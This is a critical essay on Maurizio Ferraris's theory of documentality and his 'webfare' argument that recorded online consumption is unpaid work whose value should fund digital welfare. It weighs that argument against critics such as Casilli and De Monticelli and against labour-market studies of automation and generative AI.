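# Maurizio Ferraris on automation, the end of labour and humans as consumers

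## Ferraris and his argument in outline

Maurizio Ferraris is an Italian philosopher and a full professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Turin. He also presides over Labont, a centre for ontology, and Scienza Nuova, an institute of advanced studies in Turin. According to the author's note in his *Webfare* (2024), he has written more than seventy books. Much of his work is in social ontology, the branch of philosophy concerned with what kind of thing a debt, a marriage or a government is. He based his account of such things on documents, and has since extended it to the data that people leave on the Web, and then to economics.

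Ferraris's economic argument is that as machines take over production, people's remaining contribution is their needs, and the Web has made meeting those needs a source of data and therefore of money. He concludes that some of that money should go to people in need through a form of digital welfare he calls webfare. Nearly all of this relies on his earlier theory of what a record is and does.

### Documentality

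Ferraris calls the theory documentality and summarises it in the rule "Object = Recorded Act". A social object is a social act that someone or something has recorded on a medium. Ferraris and Martino (2018) add two conditions in *What is Documediality and why Traces, Documents and Archives are Normative*. The act must involve at least two people, and it must leave an inscription on something physical, anything "from marble to neurons".

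A man who privately resolves to pay a bank a fixed sum every month owes the bank nothing and is free to change his mind. Once he and the bank have signed a mortgage, and the signatures are recorded on paper or on a server, the debt exists. It continues to exist even when he isn't thinking about it or has forgotten its terms. But if every trace of the agreement disappeared, including people's memories of it, the mortgage would no longer exist.

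The best-known rival to this rule comes from the American philosopher John Searle, for whom an object X counts as Y in a context C, as a certain piece of paper counts as a five-dollar bill in the United States. Ferraris and Martino present their own rule as a further step from Searle's. Five years later, Ferraris (2023) takes a sharper tone in *WEBFARE*, a draft of the webfare manifesto, where he attacks what he calls intentionalism, the view that social reality reflects what people collectively think or intend. He argues that platforms give services away to collect data, and that if data merely reflected collective intentions, there would be nothing to collect. A follower of Searle could probably accept that the records exist whatever anyone intends, and still hold that their status as money or debts depends on collective acceptance.

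The definition of a social act also broadens between the two texts. The 2018 article requires two people, whereas the 2023 draft defines social acts simply as human behaviour, so a solitary walk counts if a phone is logging it. Ferraris and Martino had already prepared for this change by distinguishing strong from weak documents. A murderer's fingerprint is a weak document because he did not leave it as evidence, though the police can use it as such. A marriage certificate is a strong one because the community has decided in advance how to draw it up and who must witness it. They argue that the traces people leave on the Web without noticing are strong documents from the start, since they are already written and coded, and this allows the theory to cover phone data as well as official records.

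### Recording before communication

Ferraris argues that the Web is primarily a means of recording, whereas people usually describe it as a means of information and communication. He compares the usual view to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, and his own to that of Copernicus. In the analogue world, people communicate first and record afterwards, if at all, and they use different equipment for each, speaking with the mouth and writing with the hand. Online, he points out, every communication generates a document as it takes place. Recording also happens without communication, for instance when a phone stores its own position. Online recording therefore includes all communication and more, and in that sense it comes first.

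For Ferraris, the articles, videos and posts that most people think of as the Web are therefore something like bait, or what he calls an "attractor". Free content gives people a reason to go online, where they release more information than they take in. His example is a user looking for proof that the Earth is flat. The material the user finds is worthless as astronomy, but the log of his search is good evidence of how a flat-earther behaves, and a platform can use it to sell him books. Ferraris finds the amount of false news unsurprising, since content does not have to be true to arouse interest. In a review of Ferraris's book *Documanità*, Giacomo Pezzano (2020) sums up the position as a shift of attention from the ideas the Web spreads to the forms of behaviour it collects.

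Data divide in the same way. Semantic data are content that a person can read and understand directly, such as an article or a post. Syntactic data are automatic records of behaviour, such as location or contact history, and they gain meaning only when someone compares them with many others. Ana Ilievska, who translated *Webfare* and wrote its preface, explains the difference with the example of Immanuel Kant's punctual daily walk. Kant's philosophical writings are semantic data, but his walks produced no syntactic data. Although onlookers noted the habit in diaries and biographies, there is no record of how many steps he took, which exact route he chose or how long he was out.

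If Kant had carried an iPhone, the same walk would have produced a file without his doing anything extra. That file would be dull on its own, but Ilievska imagines comparing it with Hegel's and Fichte's. A capable interpreter might then learn something about how philosophers walk, publish the findings, and sell a manual to people who hope to become philosophers by walking the same way.

By Ferraris's account, one person's data have little value until someone compares them with the records of very many other people. Unlike financial capital, which requires a decision to save or invest, this data capital builds up while people are doing other things. Ferraris and Martino give machine translation as an example of what a large quantity of data can do. In the last century people imagined a machine that could apply complex human rules, but Google's translator, by their account, came from a powerful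 calculator and an enormous stock of recorded texts.

### The argument step by step

Ferraris writes in the style of a manifesto, so he presents his premises in no fixed order and often states them together with the conclusion. In order, they are roughly as follows.

1. Machines are taking over more and more of production. This is an empirical claim and in part a forecast. The forecast has softened over time, from the replacement of all human labour to what Ferraris now calls rarefaction, a thinning out of productive jobs.

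2. Machines have no needs, and therefore no ends of their own. A computer uses electricity, but it can stand idle for a year and start again, while an organism that shuts down is dead. The contrast is empirical. The step from it to "no needs" is partly a matter of definition, because Ferraris ties the word "need" to metabolism and mortality.

3. Production is pointless without consumers. Here Ferraris is defining his terms. He uses "consumption" broadly, for the satisfying of any human need or desire, from eating to hearing a concert, and he takes consumption in this sense to be what production is for.

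4. The Web records consumption. That is an empirical claim about what devices and platforms store.

5. In aggregate, and with the right interpretation, the records yield value. This too is empirical. Ferraris has in mind the automation of further tasks, the profiling of customers, and advertising revenue.

6. Whatever yields value in this way is work. This is a definition, and a new one: work becomes any act of an organism that, through its relation to technology, can produce value.

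7. People who consume on the Web are therefore doing unpaid work. Given the new definition and the facts about recording and value, the "work" follows by inference. The "unpaid" is a further factual claim, and a debatable one, since users do get free services.

8. Part of the value should return to humanity, with priority to those in need. This is a moral claim, and no amount of evidence about data would establish it alone.

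Ferraris uses two terms of his own in the seventh step. He calls ordinary, unpaid activity "mobilization" when the Web records it and so turns it into data, which has value. "Documedia surplus value" is what the platforms gain from those records beyond what users receive in free services. Ferraris (2019) describes it as an exchange of unlike goods, in which the platforms give out generic, public information and receive specific information that is very useful for distributing products.

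In the 2023 draft, Ferraris attributes the progress of automation to the interpretation of data, so people who consume online help train the machines that replace them at work. This feedback is partly why he treats automation and the data economy as a single subject. A reader could still accept everything he says about recorded consumption and expect factories and offices to keep employing many people.

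In the moral step of the argument, Ferraris claims the proceeds for humanity as a whole, rather than asking for wages as people who have worked without pay normally would. He reasons that the value comes from the whole mass of records, and he notes that the sums would be modest if shared out among individuals. He also distrusts merit as a standard. Nobody has earned their intelligence or chosen where they were born, and people can argue without end about who deserves what, "while there is no doubt that the thirsty are thirsty", as he writes in the prologue to *Webfare*. He argues that in a society that concentrates on production, the old maxim "from each according to their abilities, to each according to their needs" always ends up favouring abilities, and needs are left to charity. Recorded consumption is supposed to change that, because people's needs now produce value as well as giving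 them a claim to it, and this double role gives the argument most of its appeal.

### From *il manifesto* to *Comunismo digitale*

Ferraris gave a short version of the argument in an article in the Italian newspaper *il manifesto* on 28 March 2019. He was writing for the left, and complained that it still lamented toil and alienation when neither word fits a person who is watching a video or posting an essay. He wrote that such a person works unpaid, as a producer of data. At that stage he proposed a European tax on the platforms' data collection as well as their advertising revenue, to stimulate the consumption of goods that automation was making cheaper.

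*Documanità*, the long systematic version, was published by Laterza in April 2021 (Labont, *Publications*). Fossati Levi (2023) reads the title as a clear reference to Ferraris's earlier book on documentality, published in Italy in 2009. The book still proposes the tax. Pezzano remarks that taxing the technology giants was not a particularly new idea, and that Ferraris does not discuss which institution would collect the money or how to handle companies based elsewhere. Pezzano sees the originality in the new concepts of work and of data. Mohr Siebeck published an English edition, *Doc-Humanity*, in 2022, and summarizes the thesis as saying that workers may be superfluous but humans are still needed.

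Ferraris wrote *Webfare* during a stay at the University of Bonn in the spring of 2023. The draft is dated 23 May 2023, and the Center for Science and Thought's *Maurizio Ferraris' book "Webfare"* (2024) announced the finished book for June 2024. *Webfare* replaces the tax proposed in *Documanità* with the virtue bank, an intermediary such as a bank, hospital or cooperative that would pool its members' data and spend the proceeds on people in need. In the acknowledgments, Ferraris thanks the bank Cassa Centrale Banca for its support.

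Ferraris published two more books in 2025. *La pelle. Che cosa significa pensare nell'epoca dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Ferraris, 2025) covers thinking and the living body, and so the part of his argument about what machines lack. *Comunismo digitale*, published by Einaudi in the autumn, is the political statement, in which he looks for a European course between the United States, where private companies keep the value of data, and China, where the state redistributes it and restricts freedom. The media page of his research project, Webfare's *Biennale dell'Economia Cooperativa. An interview with Tania Cerquitelli* (2026), includes a definition he gave to *La Stampa* on 12 November 2025, that digital communism gives back to humanity the potential value it produces on the Web through an activity that is "mainly consumption and not work". This wording is a little awkward for him because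 the 2023 draft classed the same activity as work, if only "for the moment". In *Il treno nascosto dei dati*, published in the *Corriere della Sera* on 23 December, Ferraris (2025) objected to the phrase "surveillance capitalism", arguing that surveillance without reward or punishment is not surveillance, and that the American platforms leave people free even to starve.

Ferraris seems not to have published a new book in 2026. Labont's *The Sensible (Re)Turn* (2026) lists his lecture "Nonsense and sensibility" in Turin on 14 April, and Labont's *Tracce. Intorno a Ferraris* (2026) is the programme for a day of talks about his work on 7 May. Andina and Barbero's *Philosophy of Traces* (2026), a collection of twenty-two contributions on his thought, appeared in August.

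## Automated production and human need

### How much work Ferraris expects to disappear

Ferraris's statements about the future of labour don't all agree, even within a single year. In May 2019, he said in *Human labor changes, but leftist thought is stuck in the past*, published in *il manifesto*, that work "has not disappeared" but had changed radically because machines were doing more and more of the producing. Later that year, in an essay for an architecture biennale in Shenzhen, he wrote that labour "will disappear because of automation", but immediately limited this claim to labour that aims at production and involves fatigue and alienation. In *Don Chisciotte e il web*, Ferraris (2019) calls the total automation of processes an easy prophecy, but he exempts cooks, footballers and prime ministers, whose jobs by their nature require a human being. He considers it a problem that there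 are few such jobs.

In the 2023 draft of the webfare manifesto, Ferraris writes that "labor is disappearing" and that workers will disappear too, but a few lines later he calls "rarefaction" a better word. When he imagines artificial intelligence replacing all human production, he adds in brackets that this is of course not the case and that he is assuming it for the sake of argument.

Most of these claims are consistent if "work" has two senses. Paid production shrinks but doesn't disappear, while work in Ferraris's wider sense, which includes consumption, continues. This forecast is fairly modest but vague. He doesn't say when or how fast this will happen, or how many jobs would count as few, so it is hard to see what employment figures could refute it.

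One of his reasons is cost. He thinks a machine is cheaper than any human because it "does not die and has no rights", and that this will attract investment into automating even the simple jobs that machines can't yet do. He expects drones to take over pizza delivery, for example. In the Shenzhen essay he says the same of Amazon's warehouse workers and of tomato pickers. He expects care workers to keep their jobs a little longer, until the arrival of care robots, which Italian hospitals were already testing.

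His other reason is that people online help to train their own replacements through the data they feed back. For instance, translation software improves when users correct its output, and because it is free, it attracts more users, who make more corrections.

Ferraris expects the surviving jobs to combine different skills or trades rather than be mainly technical. Designing the interface of a self-driving car, for instance, takes psychology as well as engineering, and several old trades may merge into the single job of assembling robots. He concedes that people with little schooling will struggle to get into this kind of work. He accepts that automation has reduced the number of middle-paying jobs, but he denies that the middle class is doomed or that the future belongs to specialists in science and engineering.

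In support he cites a 2013 working paper by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who ranked 702 occupations by how likely computers were to take them over. According to the editors' introduction to Ferraris's essay, recreational therapists ranked safest and telemarketers most at risk, with architects 82nd and architectural and civil drafters 305th. Ferraris takes the paper to show that creative and specialised jobs have an advantage. That reading is much less convincing now that generative AI has moved into writing and illustration, which were ranked as fairly safe.

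### Tasks and jobs

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk, meaning that they were in occupations computers could technically take over. People often misread this figure as a forecast of jobs lost. An employer who automates some of a worker's tasks may keep the worker for the rest, and may even hire more people if the service becomes cheaper and demand for it grows.

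In a chapter of Effimera's *L'enigma del valore*, an Italian e-book, the sociologist Antonio Casilli gives the example of bank tellers. Cash machines took over dispensing notes between 1980 and 2010. But banks opened more branches, 43 per cent more since 1990, and the number of tellers levelled off instead of falling, while the job changed. Casilli also cites a study of seventeen countries between 1993 and 2007 that found no significant effect of industrial robots on total hours worked. He adds that South Korea, Japan and Germany, among the most automated economies in the G20, had lower unemployment than the others in the early 2010s. This last comparison is weak evidence because a strong manufacturing sector could account for both the robots and the jobs. The evidence from cash machines and factory robots is also not much of a guide to the effects of software that writes and programs.

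A task can also pass to the customer. Ferraris points out in *Don Chisciotte e il web* that people online now act as their own bank clerks and travel agents. The travel agent loses the job even though no machine can do all of it.

Two large studies from 2025 look at generative AI directly. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from the American payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation up to July 2025. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. This estimate allows for shocks that hit a whole firm at once. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and the losses were largest where AI tends to replace tasks instead of assisting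 with them.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to chatbots in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to employment records. They compared people whose employers encouraged the use of chatbots with people whose employers did not, before and after chatbots arrived. Users saved about 3 per cent of their time on average, but the estimates rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 per cent.

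The American result looks like an early stage of rarefaction, with firms hiring fewer beginners, though it is difficult to separate the effect of AI completely from everything else that slowed hiring in technology after 2022. In the Danish study, tasks became quicker but employment did not change. Neither study covers the more capable systems released since. Together they give some support to the thinning out Ferraris describes, in particular occupations and at the entry level, but none to a general disappearance of workers.

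### Hidden work

Casilli also objects, more basically, that intelligent automation does not save labour. Machine learning depends on examples that people have to produce, clean and label. Some of these people drive or deliver for companies like Uber, whose apps record what they do. By Casilli's account, an Uber driver spends less than half the day driving and the rest on the app, producing data. Others are micro-workers, who do tasks such as data entry or content filtering that take a few minutes or less and pay from under a cent to a few euros each. For click workers in countries such as Indonesia and Bangladesh, Casilli gives rates as low as 0.00001 US cents. He asks how a job that pays 0.00001 cents differs from one that pays nothing, and places the unpaid users of Facebook and Google at the far end of the same scale.

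Amazon has run a marketplace for micro-work called Mechanical Turk since 2005. It is named after a chess-playing automaton that an engineer presented to the Austrian court in 1769, which had a person hidden inside. Casilli finds the name cynical but accurate. He argues that recorded data alone is not enough for machine translation, one of Ferraris's favourite examples of what such data can do, because someone has to mark idioms in the text and decide which sense an ambiguous word has. Systems that learn from raw text need less of this work than the ones he was describing, although people still rate and correct their answers.

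Sofritti (2021), reviewing the Italian edition of Casilli's book, says its central idea is that the "messianic" wait for automation to abolish human work is repeatedly disappointed. The objection is still current. On his website, *Digital Labor*, Casilli announces the English edition, *Waiting for Robots*, for January 2025.

Ferraris and Casilli agree on much. In *Dal Welfare al Webfare*, Ferraris (2021) cites Casilli with approval on the need to understand how much value every connected person produces. They disagree about micro-work. In the 2023 draft, Ferraris mentions micro-work without naming Casilli, alongside the CAPTCHA tests in which users train image recognition by proving that they are human. He calls all this a "surface effect" because, in his view, people produce value at a deeper level simply by living as humans.

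This reply contradicts none of Casilli's facts. It depends on paid labelling being a minor source of value next to ordinary recorded life, and Ferraris gives no figures for either to show that this is so. Casilli's conclusion also goes further than his evidence. A thousand people might label the images for a system that then does the work of many thousands for years, so the existence of hidden labour does not show whether the total amount of labour has gone up or down.

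His examples count against the claim that a machine is cheaper than any human. When people will do a task for a fraction of a cent, nobody has much reason to pay to automate it. The examples also complicate the idea that consumers teach the machines without effort. Someone in Bangladesh who labels photographs all day is producing in the old sense, doing tiring work for wages.

### From metabolism to ends

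The other half of Ferraris's case doesn't depend on how many jobs survive. He argues that even if machines could make everything, they would have no use for any of it. He makes this argument most fully in the Shenzhen essay, where he compares a hair dryer with a duck. Both use energy and give off heat. If he leaves the hair dryer in a drawer in his holiday home for three months, it will work when he plugs it in, but a duck left there will have died, and bird seed won't revive it.

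Ferraris argues that an organism's needs are urgent in a way that a machine's use of electricity never is, because an organism can't restart its metabolism. This urgency gives the organism its own end, self-preservation, which in humans develops into desire, boredom, anguish and a taste for luxuries. A machine has only the purposes that people give it. The draft manifesto gives the example of lorries queuing at the British border after Brexit. A food shortage was serious because people have to eat, whereas a blackout only stops ChatGPT until the power returns.

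The weak step in the argument is from irreversibility to purpose. A blown fuse can't be restored, but nobody thinks a fuse has purposes. The duck seems to differ because it acts to stay alive, and Ferraris does say that an organism's purpose is its own preservation. But someone could build a machine that looks for power, repairs itself, and would lose its memory in a long blackout. Ferraris could answer that its designers gave it this goal from outside. That may be right, but the argument would then depend on where a goal comes from instead of on metabolism. Human purposes may well have grown out of hunger and thirst, but it doesn't follow that purposes can't grow out of anything else.

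In his *il manifesto* article, Ferraris writes that a mechanical arm will beat any NBA star at three-pointers, but that nobody would want to watch robots play and it would make no sense to build a robot audience. The claim that nobody would watch is about taste, and it isn't quite true, since chess tournaments between computers have an online following. To the extent that it is true, it protects a kind of production, because the spectators are paying for human players. The claim about a robot audience concerns consumption, since cameras in the seats could record every basket but could not be entertained by the game.

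The draft has a shorter list of things that Ferraris thinks will always be beyond artificial intelligence: watching a film, eating a pizza and wanting to go to a concert. Eating is the easy case, because a machine that disposes of a pizza has no hunger to satisfy and no body to feed. Wanting to go to a concert is harder, because whether a machine could want something depends on what wanting is. A philosopher who explains desires by what they lead someone to do will not accept that wanting requires a body that needs food.

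### Animals and shopping agents

The reasoning about the duck implies that animals also have needs and ends. Metabolism separates organisms from machines, but it doesn't distinguish humans from other animals. Ferraris wants to say that only human animals are truly capable of consumption, so he brings in technology. Humans need equipment, such as the tin of tuna and then the tin opener, and each new piece of equipment creates further needs. A chimpanzee may use a stick, but it never leaves its environment, so it never needs warm clothes or a suitcase to put them in.

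Ferraris also thinks human need has no natural stopping point. He writes that a lion stops once it has eaten, but a child in the global South who manages not to starve will want to play, and later may join a gang or win a Nobel Prize out of the same desire for recognition.

This is a reasonable distinction, though lions do play as cubs. But it means the argument depends on both mortality, which explains why a machine has no needs, and open-ended desire, which explains why human needs can drive an economy. A dog is an awkward case between machines and humans. Companies make food and medicine to meet its needs, and it eats the food, but it neither chooses nor pays. Ferraris would presumably say that it is the owner's wishes that count economically. But then having a need isn't enough to make someone a consumer in his sense.

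An AI agent that shops for its user divides consumption between software and people. If someone asks an agent to get dinner for six for under fifty euros, the agent compares shops, picks the dishes and pays, and the six people eat. The need is still theirs, which is consistent with Ferraris's claim that machines have no needs. But the software does the choosing and buying, which most people would also call consuming. If the user tells the agent to keep the fridge full from now on, he may hardly decide what to buy.

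Ferraris considers the idea that machines might replace humans "perhaps even in consumption" and rejects it as a misunderstanding of automation. In his view, automation serves needs that cannot themselves be automated, so machines depend more on people as automation grows. A chimpanzee can use a stick but would not know what to do with a mobile phone. His argument holds for eating dinner but not for choosing it, because a software agent can make the choice, and the purchase record would then mostly describe how the agent searches.

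Ferraris tends to conflate two claims, that machines cannot need anything and that only humans can direct production. A newborn has urgent needs, but its parents decide what it eats. Software could similarly run a food system for people's benefit without those people deciding much about it. In the draft, he says the Web would cease to exist a second after humanity did, and that its dependence on human needs gives people "incalculable power" over technology. But a dairy farm depends completely on its cows, and the cows don't run the farm. People's needs also have little influence on what a market produces when those people have no money to spend, which matters for anyone who loses a wage to automation.

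Ferraris makes a separate argument about direction. In the Shenzhen essay, he says that no one would accept an automaton as a leader in place of a manager, and that people would hardly accept punishment from a machine. These claims are about what people will tolerate, which can change. The same essay says that users' data allows algorithms to plan production and distribution at Amazon. If so, machines without needs are already directing some production on behalf of people who have them.

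### De Monticelli and *Brave New World*

The philosopher Roberta De Monticelli questioned the worth of the life Ferraris predicted more than the accuracy of his prediction. Her article *The letter without the spirit is dead*, published in il manifesto on 30 April 2019, answers one of his columns on the crisis of the left. She describes his future as one in which robots do the work and people devote themselves to producing value, which as far as she can tell means "consumerism, tourism and writing". She asks how this would differ from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a society that keeps its members content with easy pleasures. She fears a "Republic of the happy" that has freed people from the distressing desire to make something of themselves.

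Ferraris replied three days later, slightly annoyed that she had treated his proposal as something of a joke. He answered that "fields and workshops are not inherently noble". His example was Auschwitz, which he described as essentially a factory where people did their jobs diligently. In his view, work is noble if and only if it produces human flourishing, and consumption is the real goal of beings who have needs, desires and therefore ends. He held the same view in the 2023 draft, where he says that people who want a return to the factories are never speaking for themselves.

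Ferraris is right that toil has no value of its own. But De Monticelli had asked what would become of people's wish to make something of themselves, which is not a defence of factories, and his own standard does not settle that question. If work is good only when it leads to flourishing, then watching videos and booking holidays should also be good only when they lead to it.

Ferraris comes closer to answering her in the epilogue to *Webfare*, where he himself raises the worry that pure consumers, "seemingly incapable of crafting even a simple pin", might decline morally and mentally. He takes this risk seriously and says it is why the new resources should go primarily into education. He hopes that with that education, people who no longer have to work side by side will be free to look after one another, though he admits this is well into utopian territory.

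## Consumption as work that produces data and value

In his reply to De Monticelli, Ferraris also wrote that the crucial thought for the left was "the recognition that consumption is work". He meant this literally. People usually call an activity work because it takes effort, because they have to do it, or because someone pays them for it. None of these normally applies to watching a film at home, so Ferraris has to redefine work to make his claim.

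### A wider definition of work

In *Webfare*, Ferraris treats an organism's act as work when a technology, such as an oar, a plough or a keyboard, enables it to produce value. Walking, for example, becomes work when the walker is pulling a rickshaw. By the same rule, he counts someone who sleeps with a smartwatch on as working, because the watch records the sleeper's body and the record can produce value.

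This definition leaves out effort, obligation and pay. In the Shenzhen essay, Ferraris asks who ever said that work was only fatigue and alienation. He concludes that holidays now create the most value, because people on holiday consume without producing anything. He is right that the usual tests for work are unreliable. Climbing a mountain for fun is exhausting but isn't work, and some people enjoy their jobs. Pay isn't essential either. Ferraris points out that until about fifty years ago people thought it normal for women to look after their families without formal recognition that this was work.

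Housework is a less helpful precedent for treating consumption as work than it looks, though. Economists who measure unpaid work often use a test that goes back to Margaret Reid in the 1930s, which counts an activity as work if you could pay someone else to do it for you. This test counts cooking as work but not eating. Ferraris values consumption because nothing can take the consumer's place, but by Reid's test that is why consumption isn't work.

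Ferraris could answer that the useful product is the record of the meal, not the meal itself, and that companies have paid for such records before. Television-ratings firms have long paid households small sums to let a meter log what they watch. This is a good answer, but the household may be selling permission rather than labour, like a homeowner who is paid to let a phone company put a mast on the roof.

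### From a flight search to revenue

Ferraris's clearest example of how an ordinary act makes money for a platform is a search for the next flight to Madrid. The traveller gets the departure time, which is all she wanted. The platform stores her location and what she did before and after the search. It compares her search with millions of others and finds patterns that help predict demand. An airline pays for these patterns because they help it fill its planes.

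Companies can earn money from the same record in other ways. A hotel in Madrid might pay to advertise on her screen, or a developer might use records of how people choose flights to train a booking program. In a 2021 article, Ferraris calls automation the most valuable result of this activity. He adds that only advertising has a visible market price, while the gains from profiling and automation are not visible outside the companies.

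The traveller's search is a case of mobilization, since it produces data as a by-product of arranging a trip. Mobilization can also happen without a search. Pezzano imagines someone who goes out for fresh air and passes an ice-cream shop. The walk leaves a record, which the shop's owner may want to use to show the walker an advert. Ferraris's examples include a driver who breaks the speed limit and a pupil that widens at the sight of something interesting. He calls such data recorded facts, as opposed to recorded acts, because they don't depend on conscious intention. This is awkward for a definition of work as an act, since the widening of a pupil is something that happens to a person.

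To explain documedia surplus value, Ferraris compares the free search with an old-fashioned telephone call. The telephone company charged for the call, and the transaction ended when the call did. After a free search, the platform keeps the record and can go on using it, and this continuing use is the source of the surplus value. The traveller can't compare her data with other people's or turn them into a forecast, even if they legally belong to her.

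Whether there is a surplus depends on how much the platform and the user each gain. Suppose an airline pays a platform 10,000 euros for a forecast based on a million searches. Each search then earns the platform one cent, and a traveller would probably have paid more than that to find out the time of her flight, so she gains more from this exchange than the platform does. To gain more than she does, the platform has to sell the same records many times or use them to automate something, and also cover the cost of its servers and staff. That is plausible for the largest platforms, but the fact that they keep records doesn't prove it.

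### The chain in *Doc-Humanity*

Ferraris (2022), in *Doc-Humanity*, asks why anyone should equate consumption with production, and answers "because it generates documents". Later in the book he argues that whatever the Web records has value, that whatever has value is labour, and that labour must receive recognition. Each step of this argument needs an extra premise.

The first link holds only if someone has a use for the record and the means to interpret it. Ferraris more or less grants this in the 2021 article, where he explains "has value" as "can be capitalised". He says that oil is worth something only in an economy where people know how to get energy from it, and coughs only if someone can record them and use them for diagnosis. But in a 2022 essay he writes that people produce the same value online whether they are learning Sanskrit or watching a football match. There is no reason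 to expect this if value depends on use, since a platform that already has a billion records of football fans may gain nothing from one more.

The record also has to be reliable. Díaz Perojo (2025), in *Reseña crítica de "El Manifiesto del Webfare"*, finds Ferraris too confident that traces yield value, because mass recording also brings noise, saturation and manipulation. A program that clicks on adverts leaves traces that make the data as a whole less reliable.

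The second link, from value to labour, is the weakest. Rain falling in a gauge produces useful records, but it isn't labour. Ferraris can exclude rain because his definition requires an organism, but he says only that the organism is "usually" human, so a cow with an activity sensor on its collar also meets the definition. To limit labour to people, he needs to explain why a person's contribution to a record is labour and a cow's is not. He might say that human needs give the whole economy its purpose, but that is a reason to care about consumers and doesn't show that what they do is labour.

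In the third link, "recognition" could mean admitting a fact, showing respect or paying. In *From Capital to Documediality*, Ferraris (2020) contrasts recognition with sustenance, as if acknowledgement now mattered more than a living. In *Doc-Humanity* he wants mobilization to receive both recognition and pay. Volunteers work without being owed wages, so the step from work to payment needs a moral premise. It would have to be something like the principle that people should share in the value they help to create, even if they never meant to create it and would have done the same thing anyway. Many readers would accept that premise, but it doesn't follow from any definition of work.

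### The analogy with Keynes

Ferraris tries to make the second link less strange by comparing it with an idea from the economist John Maynard Keynes. In the 2019 article, he argues that a bank rewards depositors for making money available for investment, not for being thrifty, as people tend to think. He says that the New Deal, the American recovery programme of the 1930s, was based on the fact that "investment was the real saving", and that digital welfare should likewise start from the idea that consumption is the real work. In both cases, a respectable activity, saving or toil, has a purpose only because of one that people look down on.

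Keynes's own claim is that total saving equals total investment, even though different people decide on each. In an economy without government or foreign trade, income is spending on consumption plus investment (Y = C + I), and saving is the income people don't consume (S = Y − C), so S = I. If households try to save more and investment doesn't rise, their lower spending reduces other people's incomes until saving equals investment again.

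Ferraris has no equation like Keynes's to relate consumption to labour, and the analogy doesn't specify how much work an evening of films involves. Keynes's equation shows that consumption is part of the demand for output. If people consume less and investment stays the same, income falls and firms lay off workers. Employment therefore depends on consumers, but this doesn't make consumers employees.

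The same is true of an example Ferraris takes from Plato, in which the rider, not the saddler, judges whether a saddle is good. The rider may well determine which saddlers stay in business, but he hasn't made a saddle by judging one.

The analogy therefore shows that production depends on demand, which was as true in Plato's day as in Keynes's. Ferraris says that consumption could not count as work before, because it left no traces and generated no knowledge. In the 2021 article, he argues that consumers have always created use value, since a thing is useful only if it is useful to someone. Now that the Web records them, they also create exchange value, which is what a thing will fetch on a market. This new part of the claim depends on the data, not on Keynes's ideas.

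Ferraris also says that consumption can secure full employment better than production can, because everyone consumes. But full employment matters largely because jobs give people an income. If a government reclassified an unemployed man who watches videos as employed, its employment statistics would improve, but he would have no more money to spend. Ferraris does want the platforms to pay, and that payment would help the man whether or not anyone called his viewing work.

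### Exploitation and participation

Díaz Perojo considers the move from work as production to life as productivity one of the most suggestive in *Webfare*, but he also objects to it. He argues that if leisure, browsing and expressing emotion are all work, the concept of work blurs the line between exploitation and participation and loses much of its critical force.

A courier who delivers a pizza and the customer who follows him on a map are both working in Ferraris's sense, because both produce data. But only the courier gets tired, and only he loses his income if the app blocks him. Ferraris nearly erases this difference in the Shenzhen essay, where he proposes to think of Amazon as a company whose employees are its users and not its warehouse workers. Until drones replace the warehouse workers, it seems odd to deny that they are employees.

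Ciccarelli (2022), in *Divenire classe*, gives a Marxist reason for keeping the narrower concept. He sees labour as a social relationship of conflict between people who sell their capacity to work and the owners of capital. He criticises theorists who see only an individual dealing with an algorithm, and those who equate human nature with the production of data. On this view, the courier is a worker because he has to sell his labour to get by, while the customer is in a different position, however much data she produces.

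Ferraris has two replies. First, he has a separate word for what the customer does, and he says in *Webfare* that the platforms profit mostly from "non-coercive mobilization" and seldom from underpaid labour. Second, he can say that exploitation doesn't require suffering. In the 2021 article he calls the platforms factories that don't pay their workers. The workers don't see the problem or complain, because they are neither tired nor bored.

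The second reply is sound but limited. A man whose business partner cheats him is a victim even if he is happy. But the customer's complaint would then be about an unfair division of the proceeds, while the courier can also complain about the company's power over him. To express both complaints, Ferraris needs to distinguish free from forced activity and easy from exhausting activity, which his definition of work does not do. He can make these distinctions under the heading of mobilization, but then it is hard to see what he gains by calling mobilization work, apart from suggesting that someone owes the user money.

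### Who creates the value of data

Ferraris concedes much of the argument a platform might make, that users contribute very little because they leave traces without trying, while the company builds the service, stores the records and pays for the computing needed to interpret them. In the 2022 essay, he says it would be unfair to deprive the platforms of the data, because they invested in research and saw its value before anyone else did. In *Webfare* he admits that without the large internet companies nobody would even collect the records.

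Ferraris answers that without users, platforms would have no data to collect and no reason to collect any, since they would have no one to advertise to or automate for. He treats value as a relation between users and platforms, so neither has it alone. Pezzano concludes that data can belong both to the users who generate them and to the platforms that collect them. He gives the example of the brightness of the room a user is in, which the user gives away without having had it as data beforehand. The example also supports the platform, because if the datum didn't exist until a phone measured it, whoever made the phone and its software can fairly claim to have produced it.

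Both sides may be necessary without contributing equally. One way to divide a joint gain is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Suppose the data of k users are worth f(k) with the platform and nothing without it. With n users, the platform's share is the average of f(0), f(1) and so on up to f(n), and the users divide the rest.

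If each user's data add the same amount of value, the platform gets half and the users share the other half. If a small sample contains nearly all the useful information, the platform gets almost everything. If the data are worthless until nearly everyone has joined, almost everything goes to the users. This is only one idea of a fair division, but it shows that the split depends on how quickly additional data stop being useful.

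How much each user's data adds depends on the use. To forecast how many people will want to fly to Madrid, a few thousand well-chosen searches may do almost as well as a million, which favours the platform. To show a traveller an advert that suits her, the platform needs her own record, so each user adds something. Ferraris stresses that data must be compared with very many other data, but this helps the users' case only if the number really has to be very large.

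### Synthetic data

Ferraris says in the 2021 article that data, unlike oil, never run out and will become more and more useful. He also describes artificial intelligence as a distillate of people's mobilization on the Web. However, developers can also train a system on synthetic data, which a program generates rather than records from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The method suits tasks in which a computer can check the answer, including much of mathematics and programming. A model produces many attempts, the checker picks out the correct ones, and the developer trains the model on those, so nobody has to browse the Web to produce these data.

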